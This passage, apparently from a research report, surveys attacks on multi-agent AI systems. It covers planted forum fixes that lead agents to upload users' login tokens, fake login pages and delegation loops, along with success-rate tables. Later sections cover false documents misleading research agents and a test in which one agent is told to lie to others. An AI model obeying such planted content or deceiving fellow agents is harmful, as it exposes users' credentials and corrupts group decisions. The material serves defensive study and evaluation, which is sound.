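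In one attack, a link in an email led to a fake Amazon login page, and the attack succeeded if the system entered the user's real password. In the other, an online shop returned an error at checkout, and a planted forum post offered a false fix that would send the user's login tokens to the attacker. This closely resembles the false status report in the hotel example. The user had asked the system to look online for fixes and apply them, which gave forum authors some authority over how to repair the checkout, but not over where to send login tokens. The table gives the attack success rate over 36 runs for each combination:

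| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, several agents | False fix, one agent | False fix, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Two models that mostly resisted an attack when working alone often failed when the work was divided between agents. In the false-fix attack, the research agent found the forum post and asked the file agent to save the login tokens to a file and later to upload it. By the time of the upload, the file agent no longer had the information that the file contained secrets, so the research agent's request looked like a routine task.

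Malla and Siby designed a third attack that requires more than one agent. Two web pages led a shopping agent and a research agent to delegate to each other until the system crashed. When the agents had no extra safety instructions, the attack succeeded in all 12 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 58% with GPT-5.4. It never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually identified the request as suspicious. The crash depended on how CrewAI handles unfinished delegations, so other frameworks might react differently.

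The most recent evidence is more encouraging about plain instructions. In November 2026, Wang and Mannby reported tests on Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 as orchestrator and on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both systems had weaker models read a collection of files. They resisted explicit instructions to AI readers wherever the researchers tested them, but forged records that simply stated something false often got through. A false status report is more like such a record than a command, so resistance to plain instructions may not extend to it. Neither study repeated Triedman and colleagues' attack, so its success rate on the latest models is uncertain.

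### Do extra agents filter attacks out?

There is a reasonable argument that dividing the work should make a system safer. Each agent rewrites what it receives for its own task, so a planted passage may disappear from a summary, and each additional model has another chance to notice the attack. If an attack needs k agents in a row to act on it or pass it on, its probability of success is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

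Here pᵢ is the probability that agent i does what the attack needs once the attack has reached it. For a copied instruction, pᵢ is the rate at which agent i obeys it, and these rates are now fairly low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 8.5%, three agents that reacted independently would all obey about 6 times in 10,000.

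The same formula gives a very different result for a false status report, because the later agents only need to do their normal work. If the first agent is deceived 8.5% of the time and each of the other two acts on what it receives 90% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.085 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 6.9%, of cases, so the later agents stop few of the attacks that get past the first. The first probability may also be higher than 8.5%, since passing on error messages is part of the agent's job.

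Two further effects weaken the argument, even for copied instructions. Agents that run on the same model probably share its weaknesses, so text that has persuaded one is more likely than average to persuade the next. Systems with more searching agents also read more pages. If four agents each read a hostile page and each has an independent 8.5% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.915⁴, or about 30%.

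Experiments provide some evidence of filtering. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents running on models from 2024. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for attacks through messages between agents and 28% for attacks that manipulated the orchestrator. But these were different attacks, so filtering may not explain the lower rates. The attacks that manipulated the orchestrator also did the most damage when they succeeded.

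Naik and colleagues varied the number of agents directly. The next table shows how many user questions it took, on average, for one theft from a medium-sized database when the attacker did not know its structure. A lower number means a more vulnerable system:

| Model | Copying data: database agent alone | Copying data: with orchestrator | Emailing data: three agents | Emailing data: five agents |
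|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | never | never |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | 450 | never | never |

Adding an orchestrator made GPT-4.1 about five times as vulnerable but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly safer. Adding two agents that had no part in the theft halved the attack's success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash and hardly changed it for the GPT-4.1 models. The numbers from 250 upwards are based on only one or two successful thefts. The retrieval study by Chang, Bao and colleagues found a much larger difference, with the multi-agent system more vulnerable.

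A multi-agent system may stop an attack by accident. GPT-5.2 resisted the false fix more often with several agents, but Malla and Siby found that when the attack failed in the multi-agent GPT systems, it was usually because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. In other runs, an agent summarised the forum post without reading its body, so the planted text never entered the system. These mistakes would also stop the system from applying a genuine fix.

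Summarising can also hide an attack from an agent that would have recognised it. When Naik and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4, their most resistant model, in charge of sub-agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, their most vulnerable, the theft succeeded once in 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, leaving Claude Sonnet 4 no sign that it came from an attacker. When the models swapped roles, the attack never succeeded in four of six conditions and needed at least 84 questions in the other two. In this pairing, the resistance of the model that read the hostile text mattered more than that of the orchestrator.

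An orchestrator may follow a sub-agent that has gone wrong even when another sub-agent contradicts it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in 27,826 valid runs. Each orchestrator had four sub-agents, one with a harmful or careless goal and three that worked for the user. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 72% of cases on average, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing so in about half and Kimi K3 in 92%. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

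Mao and colleagues assigned the risky goal themselves, so their results describe what happens after an injection succeeds, not how often injections succeed. Contradictions were uncommon, and the risky sub-agent prevailed over a contradiction in only 760 runs. One pair of runs did involve an injected web page. In one, the orchestrator identified the instruction as untrusted. In the other, where the system presented weaker sub-agents as top models, the orchestrator missed the instruction and the sub-agent deleted a file. The runs used different sub-agents as well as different labels, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

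An orchestrator is better able to catch an attack if it can read the original text. In Wang and Mannby's tests of Claude Code, when Claude Opus 5 opened the file itself, it pointed out in all 180 runs that the forged record lacked the usual reference number. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read the file for it, only 96 of the 180 reports mentioned the missing number.

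## How one agent's false information changes a group's answer

A false claim can change what a group of agents does even if it contains no instructions. The false room price on the hotel's page misleads the whole system, although every agent does its job properly.

Filters that look for injected instructions do not help here. A probe that checks tool results for text directing the agent is not designed to flag a price, and the false price is worded like a true one. It is false because it differs from what the hotel charges, and that amount appears nowhere on the page.

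An agent can catch the false price only by comparing it with something else, such as another page, its own training or information from another agent. Multi-agent systems may have an advantage here, because agents that have not read the false information may be able to correct or outvote one that has.

### A vote among three agents

Suppose three agents independently choose between two answers and the majority decides. An uninformed agent, which has read nothing about the question, is right with probability 0.8. A misinformed agent, which has read a misleading passage, is right with probability 0.4.

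If all three are uninformed, the majority is right when all of them are right or exactly two are. If one is misinformed, the majority is right when both uninformed agents are right, or when only one of them is and the misinformed agent agrees with it. The remaining cases follow in the same way:

| Misinformed agents | Calculation | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 0.896 |
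| 1 | 0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.6²) + 0.2 × 0.4² | 0.544 |
| 3 | 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 | 0.352 |

The first misinformed agent lowers the group's accuracy by 0.128, the second by 0.224 and the third by 0.192. The first does the least damage because the group still answers correctly whenever both uninformed agents are right, which happens 64% of the time. The group therefore looks fairly robust to one misinformed agent, although no agent has corrected another. Voting also exaggerates whatever most of the agents tend to do, so three uninformed agents are more accurate than one (0.896 against 0.8), and three misinformed agents are less accurate than one (0.352 against 0.4).

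The calculation assumes that the uninformed agents already know something about the answer. In the hotel system, the analyst and the planner do not know next month's room rates. If the two uninformed agents could only guess, each would be right half the time, and a vote with one misinformed agent would be right with probability 0.45. Outvoting works for questions that the other agents can answer without the web, but a searching agent is least needed for those questions.

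### The MINT passages

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how real models behave when some agents have read something false. "Benign" means that no agent tries to deceive the others.

The researchers used three models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, on three kinds of question. For WinoGrande, the models must use common sense to choose which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. For ETHICS, they judge whether most people would consider a described action ethical. For Complex Web Questions, they write free-text answers to factual questions that take several steps to work out.

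MINT is a collection of 10,278 passages of false information written by Llama-3.3. For each of 1,142 questions, the model wrote a plain false statement that pointed towards a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire, propaganda and conspiracy theory. One question is which neighbour of Vietnam has the calling code 855. The answer is Cambodia, but the passages focus on Laos, whose code is 856, and on how easily people confuse the two.

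An agent received a passage as extra information, with no hint that it might be false. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler of the same length changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception, and relevant true passages raised it. The false content, rather than the added text, therefore caused the drop.

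The style of the false statement made little difference, changing the odds of a wrong answer by no more than about a third compared with the plain version. A filter for sensational or manipulative language would miss the plain statements, which misled the models about as often as the others.

For the experiments with several agents, the researchers kept only passages that two other models, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, had judged misleading. This left 98 questions from Complex Web Questions, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. On ETHICS, the selected passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.57 to 0.81, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 for the rejected ones, so the group results describe unusually effective misinformation. The two judges were also among the models tested, but the three models' vulnerability ranking stayed the same when a model had no part in selecting its own passages.

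### Discussion compared with voting

In each debate, three copies of one model discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. If the vote was tied, they continued for up to two more rounds. None, one, two or all three of the copies had the same false passage.

If such a group survives one misinformed agent, the reason may be the discussion or merely the count of votes. To separate the two, Becker and colleagues also had three copies answer without seeing one another's messages, with the same number misinformed, and took the majority answer. The next table compares both with the earlier calculation, using GPT-OSS on WinoGrande. This model suits the comparison because a single copy scored 0.83 without the passage and 0.39 with it, close to the assumed 0.8 and 0.4:

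| Misinformed agents | Calculated vote | Measured vote, no discussion | Discussion, then vote | Discussion, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.896 | 0.814 | 0.852 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.470 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0.481 | 0.477 |

The measured accuracy of the group's vote hardly changes with one misinformed agent but falls sharply with two. Independent agents would not behave like this, but copies of one model tend to give the same answer when they have the same text. If they always did, the calculated accuracy would stay at 0.8 with one misinformed agent and drop to 0.4 with two. The measured figures are closer to these values than to those calculated for independent agents.

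With one misinformed agent, discussion was not significantly better than voting without discussion for any model or task. On ETHICS, it was worse by 0.07 to 0.12 for all three models, though only the largest difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Discussion gives the misinformed agent a chance to persuade the others, who would otherwise outvote it.

When two or three agents were misinformed, discussion usually made the group's answers more accurate than a vote without discussion. The largest gain was 0.24, for GLM-4.7 on ETHICS with all three agents misinformed. The exception was Llama-3.3 on WinoGrande, where discussion lowered accuracy by 0.07. Even after discussion, three misinformed agents were 0.16 to 0.45 less accurate than a single uninformed agent for every model and task.

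Without misinformation, discussion and voting gave nearly the same results, as Choi and colleagues' theorem about debate would suggest. The theorem treats each message as a vote, so it cannot explain the recovery among misinformed agents, who must have responded to something in the arguments besides the number of votes for each answer. But the prompt format may explain part of the recovery, because a model may weigh a passage differently depending on where it appears. Debaters received the passage in their role description, while the agents that only voted received it alongside the question.

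Discussion also costs more. A debate used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for three separate answers.

### Dissent and speaking order

Misinformed agents were not especially persuasive. In the debates with one misinformed agent, that agent gave the intended wrong answer in the first round 30 to 64% of the time. It then disagreed with a given uninformed agent in 50 to 93% of cases, while two uninformed agents disagreed with each other in 7 to 39%.

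With GPT-OSS on WinoGrande, the misinformed agent spread its wrong answer by disagreeing often. After the first round, an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed one 71% of the time, and in 28% of those cases it held the misinformed agent's answer a round later. It therefore had a 0.71 × 0.28, or about 20%, chance of switching to that answer. Two uninformed agents disagreed only 7% of the time, but one adopted the other's answer in 71% of those cases, which gives 0.07 × 0.71, or about 5%. Each disagreement with the misinformed agent was less likely to change an uninformed agent's answer, but these disagreements were ten times as common. Uninformed agents were more persuasive partly because they are usually right when they disagree.

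Uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed one were more likely to adopt its answer when it spoke last in the round (24 to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0 to 17%). Some of this difference may come from the counting method. When the misinformed agent speaks first, the others hear its answer before stating their own, so those that still disagree have already resisted it once, which is not the case when it speaks last.

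Becker and colleagues also ran WinoGrande debates with five agents and found that uninformed majorities seldom corrected a misinformed agent's answer. Of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer, only 10 to 36% ended with the correct one. When these groups reached the right answer, they did so mainly by outvoting the misinformed agent.

### Voting or consensus

The researchers compared voting with a rule they call consensus, which makes the last speaker's answer the group's answer. The last speaker has read the whole exchange, but if it is the misinformed agent, the other agents cannot outvote it.

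In consensus, the last speaker in a debate decides the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, voting after the debate was more accurate than consensus by 0.06 to 0.13 on ETHICS for all three models and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS. For Llama-3.3 on ETHICS, accuracy was 0.877 when three copies voted without discussion, 0.807 when they debated and then voted, and 0.675 when the last speaker decided. When all three agents were misinformed, consensus matched voting after a debate or beat it by up to 0.09. Consensus beat voting without discussion by up to 0.28 with three misinformed agents and up to 0.29 with two.

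In the five-agent debates, consensus was at least as accurate as voting in almost every case, including those with only one misinformed agent. This may be partly because a single agent is less likely to speak last in a group of five. For GLM-4.7, much of the difference arose because the scoring program could not read some final answers and counted them as lost votes.

A designer who expects few agents to be misinformed should therefore prefer a vote, and one who expects most to be misinformed should let an agent decide after reading the discussion. In practice, it is hard to know which case applies. If three agents search and all open the same wrong page, all three are misinformed, even if the designer counts them as separate checks.

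In the hotel system, the planner decides after reading the reports, without a vote. It resembles the last speaker, except that it has not seen the false page itself. It may also have no other report of the price to compare, because only the searching agent has looked it up.

### True information from one agent

One agent's true information can also spread. Becker and colleagues gave either one or all three agents a passage that supported the correct answer. On WinoGrande, one informed agent produced 48 to 81% of the improvement that three produced, while one misinformed agent caused 25 to 28% of the loss that three caused. On Complex Web Questions, the ranges were 27 to 50% for one informed agent and 8 to 35% for one misinformed agent, though GLM-4.7 showed no such difference.

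These percentages overstate the effect of true information. The models already answered most WinoGrande questions correctly, so three true passages raised accuracy by only 0.05 to 0.08, while three false ones lowered it by 0.17 to 0.23. In absolute terms, one informed agent raised accuracy by 0.03 to 0.05, and one misinformed agent lowered it by 0.04 to 0.06. On ETHICS, where accuracy had little room to rise, true passages had no measurable effect.

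A vote without any discussion would produce a similar asymmetry. In the earlier calculation, the first misinformed agent accounts for 24% of the total loss. If a true passage raised an agent's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9, a vote would be right with probability 0.928 with one informed agent and 0.972 with three, so the first would account for 42% of the gain. The results are therefore only weak evidence that agents recognise true information. They also show that a rule against listening to the agent with outside information would have a drawback, as it would for a system such as InfoDelphi, which relies on private documents.

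### A warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, they added a sentence to every agent's task, warning that any extra information might be unreliable and telling the agent to check it against its own knowledge and the question. When all three agents were misinformed, this raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The largest gains were for GPT-OSS on WinoGrande, where accuracy rose from 0.475 to 0.650 under voting and from 0.448 to 0.727 under consensus. Without misinformation, the same debates scored about 0.85.

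The warning helped less when one agent was misinformed and the group voted, because the other agents often outvoted that agent even without the warning. The clear gains were 0.06 to 0.10, on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS, on ETHICS.

A warning could also make agents reject true information, so the researchers repeated the test with true passages and with none. Under voting, they found no significant drop in scores. Under consensus, the warning lowered GLM-4.7's score on WinoGrande by 0.05 when all three agents had a true passage and by 0.07 when none had a passage.

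The warning helps only if the agent has something to check the report against. A model learns common sense, moral judgement and many of the facts in Complex Web Questions during training, but not next month's room rate. If the planner were told to distrust the searching agent's report, it would have no better figure of its own. The same distrust could also make it dismiss a true report that the tram line is closed, if its training data show trams running every ten minutes. For current facts, a warning needs to lead to another search.

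The second defence was a verifier, an additional agent that read the discussion before the vote and listed claims that the question did not support. It changed between 2 and 25% of final answers but did not reliably improve accuracy, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3 and GLM-4.7 on ETHICS by 0.07 and 0.08. Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to timing, since the agents had already stated their solutions. The verifier's task was also poorly suited to finding falsehoods, because true outside information goes beyond the question just as false information does, and the verifier had no search tool to tell them apart.

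### False sources in research agents' reports

In the MINT experiments, agents were given passages and could not search for others. The models were also much weaker than the strongest available. Several other studies from 2026 tested research agents, which search repeatedly and write up their findings, and some of these studies used stronger models. These agents could have found the truth by searching further, but they often didn't.

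In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four small internets with 15,476 articles about invented organisations and events, so that models could not answer from memory. They placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. The true articles remained available, and the agent could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 made about the same number of tool calls per question (6.6, compared with 6.5 without the false article), and the models remained confident in their wrong answers.

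People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. They were a small group, worked in only one of the four internets, and knew the content was invented, so the comparison mainly shows that the answers could be found. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models on 100 research tasks. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and also delivered all its March shipments on time. No document states the answer. The agent has to combine certificates, schedules and arrival records, and two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking trade review that names a different supplier, and left everything else in place. The table gives accuracy without and with the false document. The last column is the share of previously correct answers that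 changed to the false one:

| Model | Without | With | Changed to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

In every GPT-5.4 run with the false document, the search also returned at least one true record. But the agent searched 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Stopping early does not explain every failure, because two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely ended with the false answer even though the agent had already received records that contradicted it.

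A simple model in the paper shows why competence alone does not protect an agent. Suppose the agent never errs once it has found the records that refute the false claim, and finding them takes m steps. After reading the false document, it has a probability s of stopping before each step. It then gives the false answer with probability

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If the refutation takes four steps and the agent stops before each with probability 0.2, it gives the false answer 59% of the time. A larger search budget makes no difference, because the agent has already stopped. Both the number of steps and the stopping probability are illustrative, since the researchers did not estimate them.

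The false document has an advantage in these tasks because it states its answer outright, while the true answer has to be worked out. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%. (The 12% comes from the single run used for these additional tests, while the table averages three runs.) Many questions on the real web have a page that states the right answer, so the drops in the table are probably larger than an ordinary search would produce. The hotel's price may be more like these tasks if the true rate appears only after a visitor enters dates in a booking form.

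GPT-5.4 answered 91% of the tasks correctly despite the false document when it was given all the records and didn't have to search. It could therefore weigh the evidence, but it often failed to collect it when searching. A general instruction to verify what it found raised accuracy only from 12% to 28%. Two instructions that specifically told it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised accuracy to 67% and 64%, but the researchers wrote them knowing what kind of document they had planted.

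The search method seems to offer little protection. With keyword search, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 of the same tasks without the false document, and it changed all 23 answers when the document was present. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), in which one of six agents deliberately spreads invented claims, also reports that agents accepted those claims at similar rates with different search methods.

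### When the false source arrives

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied long reports instead of short answers. For each of 100 research tasks, they had a model write documents supporting one false conclusion. They added these documents, which contained no instructions to the agent, to the search results of two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

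No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. The share peaked at 61.0% with three, so an attacker would gain little from planting more than one.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access all judged it misleading. Those five included the three models that ran the research systems. These three models identified the false claims when asked to check them, but often accepted the same claims while writing a report.

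Timing had the largest effect on whether reports adopted the false documents' conclusion. The share that did was 40.5% when the documents entered before the research began, 44.2% when they entered during the search, and 85.5% when they entered just before the final writing stage. At that last stage, no further research follows that could displace the error. The late-stage result is a concern for systems in which a sub-agent reports shortly before the orchestrator decides, although the study did not test that arrangement separately.

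The position of the false documents in the results had little effect on adoption, which was 66.2% when they came first among ten results and 64.5% when they came last. Shah and Ozgur suspected that agents rely too heavily on the top result, but they tested only that position. These figures suggest that an agent may be nearly as vulnerable to a false page further down.

The apparent source had more influence. The next table shows the share of misled reports with three false documents. In the first three rows the documents looked like research papers, and in the last three they named a highly authoritative institution:

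| Apparent source | DeerFlow and WebThinker | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

False documents benefited more from looking like papers than from naming a prestigious institution, except with Gemini Deep Research, a Google product that largely ignored low-authority papers. A model had made up the institutions along with the documents, so an agent that gives more weight to a respected name is relying on the document's own claim about who wrote it. The Gemini figures may also overstate the risk from web search, because the researchers supplied the documents as the user's own files while the product searched the web as usual.

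DeerFlow, which divides the work among a planner, a researcher and a reporter, adopted the false conclusion in 67% of reports, compared with 55% for WebThinker. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DeerFlow passes retrieved documents to the reporter largely intact, while WebThinker condenses them and may lose the false claim. Condensing could also remove accurate information from the documents.

Readers are unlikely to notice the error in a finished report. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a report may contain dozens of citations and readers check few of them, so a false conclusion can gain credibility from the correct citations around it.

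Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where 60 to 76% of reports were misled, depending on the model. An instruction to treat sources as unverified until other evidence confirmed them lowered this to between 37 and 57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20 and 58%. This agent may have done better than the verifier in the MINT debates because it could search and the verifier could not. Using both defences lowered the rate to 15% for the best model, but the rate for the weakest, Intern-S1-Pro, was 62%, higher than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the agent it was checking, so it could find the false documents again and accept them as confirmation.

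## Telling independent evidence from repeated claims

An agent that looks for a second source on a claim may find only a repetition of the first. Suppose the searching agent in the hotel system reports the false price of 140 euros. The analyst repeats it in a comparison, and the payment agent repeats it when asking the planner to approve the charge. The planner now has three messages with the same price, but all three depend on one page that only the searching agent read.

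More searching does not necessarily produce more independent evidence. Three search agents might open a booking portal, a travel blog and a city guide, and find the same hotel price of 140 euros on each. If all three sites copied the price from the hotel's page, the planner would receive any error on that page three times.

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and which agents it passed through. It would show that the three messages all lead back to one address. It would show that the three pages were copied only if the record continued past their addresses to the hotel's page. Two sources are independent if they gathered their information separately, so that an error in one is no reason to expect the same error in the other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) distinguishes independence from similar wording, which a program can measure,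 and from truth, since independent sources can both be wrong.

### What a repeated claim is worth

Suppose the planner starts with even odds that the room costs 140 euros, and that a site is four times as likely to list this price if the price is right as if it is wrong. One listing raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three independent listings raise them to 4³, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. Three copies of one listing leave the probability at 80%.

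Many real cases fall in between, because sources share some information and gather some of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If k estimates have errors of equal variance and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Three estimates are worth 3 at a correlation of 0, 1.5 at 0.5 and about 1.07 at 0.9.

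*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents reading different pages may still make correlated errors, because they may share a model family, document collection or search tool.

### How often pages copy one another

Metales and colleagues searched for near-copies in 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. They found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because their sample included only about 28% of the collection and so missed many of the matching articles.

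An AI assistant labelled 150 of the matched pairs, and two of the researchers checked some of the labels. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same news-agency story. Another 40 pairs came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, and eight reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

A program that compares wording can find copies only if they keep much of the original wording. One such program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. The researchers so also measured how many of the names in a later report were missing from the earlier one. This separated the models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source. Neither method would help much with a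 room rate, which is a single number with no wording to compare.

### Do models discount copies?

To test whether language models count copies as confirmations, Metales and colleagues showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The models could not know the answers, and without a report they accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

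| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

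The two small models accepted claims far more often with three copies from different outlets than with one report, and the note about the copies' common source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims backed by a single report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to both notes, but it overreacted to the one about the common source. Three reprints of one story should count as one report, yet it accepted 64% of the claims with one report and none with three reprints and the note. It accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates throughout, so the note also led it to reject true claims. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, it gave that answer for every claim with the note.

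A developer can instead remove the copies before the model sees them. The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles, grouped the articles that their detectors linked, and showed the model one report from each group. Without this filter, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67% of false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the repeated reports were copies, 14% when they were rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites included invented details that made them look like fresh reporting. The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. It doesn't help when outlets agree on a falsehood and write it up separately.

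An instruction to count each source once takes less work, but it can discard real evidence. If three guests review a hotel on the same booking site after separate stays, counting the site once discards two first-hand reports. Shao and colleagues measured this effect with artificial problems in which two sources each issued three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly each source's reports depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly. Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as one independent report if they were pure copies, as much as three if their errors were unrelated, and an amount in between otherwise.

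When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 problems, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The instruction also hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when errors were unrelated, but helped it when the reports were copies. A designer therefore has to know how the sources depend on each other before telling a model how to count them, and a planner rarely has that information.

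### One false witness among five agents

The agents' own observations can also overlap, which lets each agent partly check the others. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how well groups use such overlaps when one member lies in *When Truth Is Distributed*. Their framework, ForesightSafety-TIDE, has 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each know only part of the story and have to work out where the object ends up. The four honest agents can always find the answer by combining what they know.

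In one story, Amelia moves a turnip from a green pantry to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas returns it to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas saw the last move. Hannah reports that move correctly in the honest version, but in the deceptive version she adds that the turnip later went back to the bottle. In other stories, the false witness claims to have watched for longer than it did, or presents an old but true report as the latest one.

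The agents first answer alone, then read everyone's testimony, and then discuss it for three rounds. The researchers ran both versions of each story with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, using little or no reasoning before the answers. They counted the final votes of the four agents other than the key witness, and a majority needed three of them:

| Outcome | Honest runs | Deceptive runs |
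|---|---|---|
| Majority for the correct place | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the false witness's place | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.50% | 42.22% |
| Majority for another place | 0.56% | 0.28% |

About 85% of the final gap in correct majorities between the honest and deceptive runs had appeared by the time the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion produced more correct majorities in the honest runs and more wrong ones in the deceptive runs. Grok-4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent lied.

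The fall from 72.50% to 14.17% overstates how badly the agents reasoned. The agents were told that at most one of them might be unreliable, but not which one. The evidence in each deceptive run was designed to fit exactly two accounts, one ending in the true place and one in the false place. "Unknown" was therefore a defensible answer, and the clearer failure is that 43.33% of the groups settled on the false account.

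They did so even though the second witness still told the truth. Other agents agreed with the false testimony far more often than with the true testimony (70.7% against 25.4%). By the last round, 57.6% of the agents that had not seen the final move were citing evidence from both witnesses, but fewer than 45% of these voted for the correct place. Among agents that relied on only one witness, the false account had also travelled further by the last round, through an average of 2.66 steps against 1.33 for the true one. An agent several steps away may mistake the intermediate messages for additional support unless each one names the original witness.

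### After the false witness leaves

In a test with GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues then removed the key witness before the discussion. The other four agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 stories when the witness left without testifying, but in only 37 when it left after giving false testimony. The latter result was close to the one when the lying witness stayed and argued. The false account persisted because the honest agents cited it to one another. A designer who removes a compromised agent therefore also has to find the messages in which other agents have repeated its claims.

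Another test added three observers who had seen none of the events. When they only read the finished discussion, they reached about as many correct majorities as the participants (32 against 31) but far fewer wrong ones (18 against 51). When they took part, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct ones fell too. The observers went back to the original testimonies in the middle of the discussion and seldom endorsed either one. This caution was mostly an improvement because the evidence could not settle the question, but it would be less useful to a planner that has to book a room by a deadline.

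TIDE's false witness knows the truth and has instructions to hide it. A searching agent misled by a hotel's page believes its own report, as the misinformed agents in the MINT study did. It can show the page when asked, and it has no reason to defend the price if a second search contradicts it. The runs in which the witness leaves are a closer comparison, because the group receives one false report and nobody deliberately keeps defending it. Even then, the group can't question the departed witness as it could the misled searching agent.

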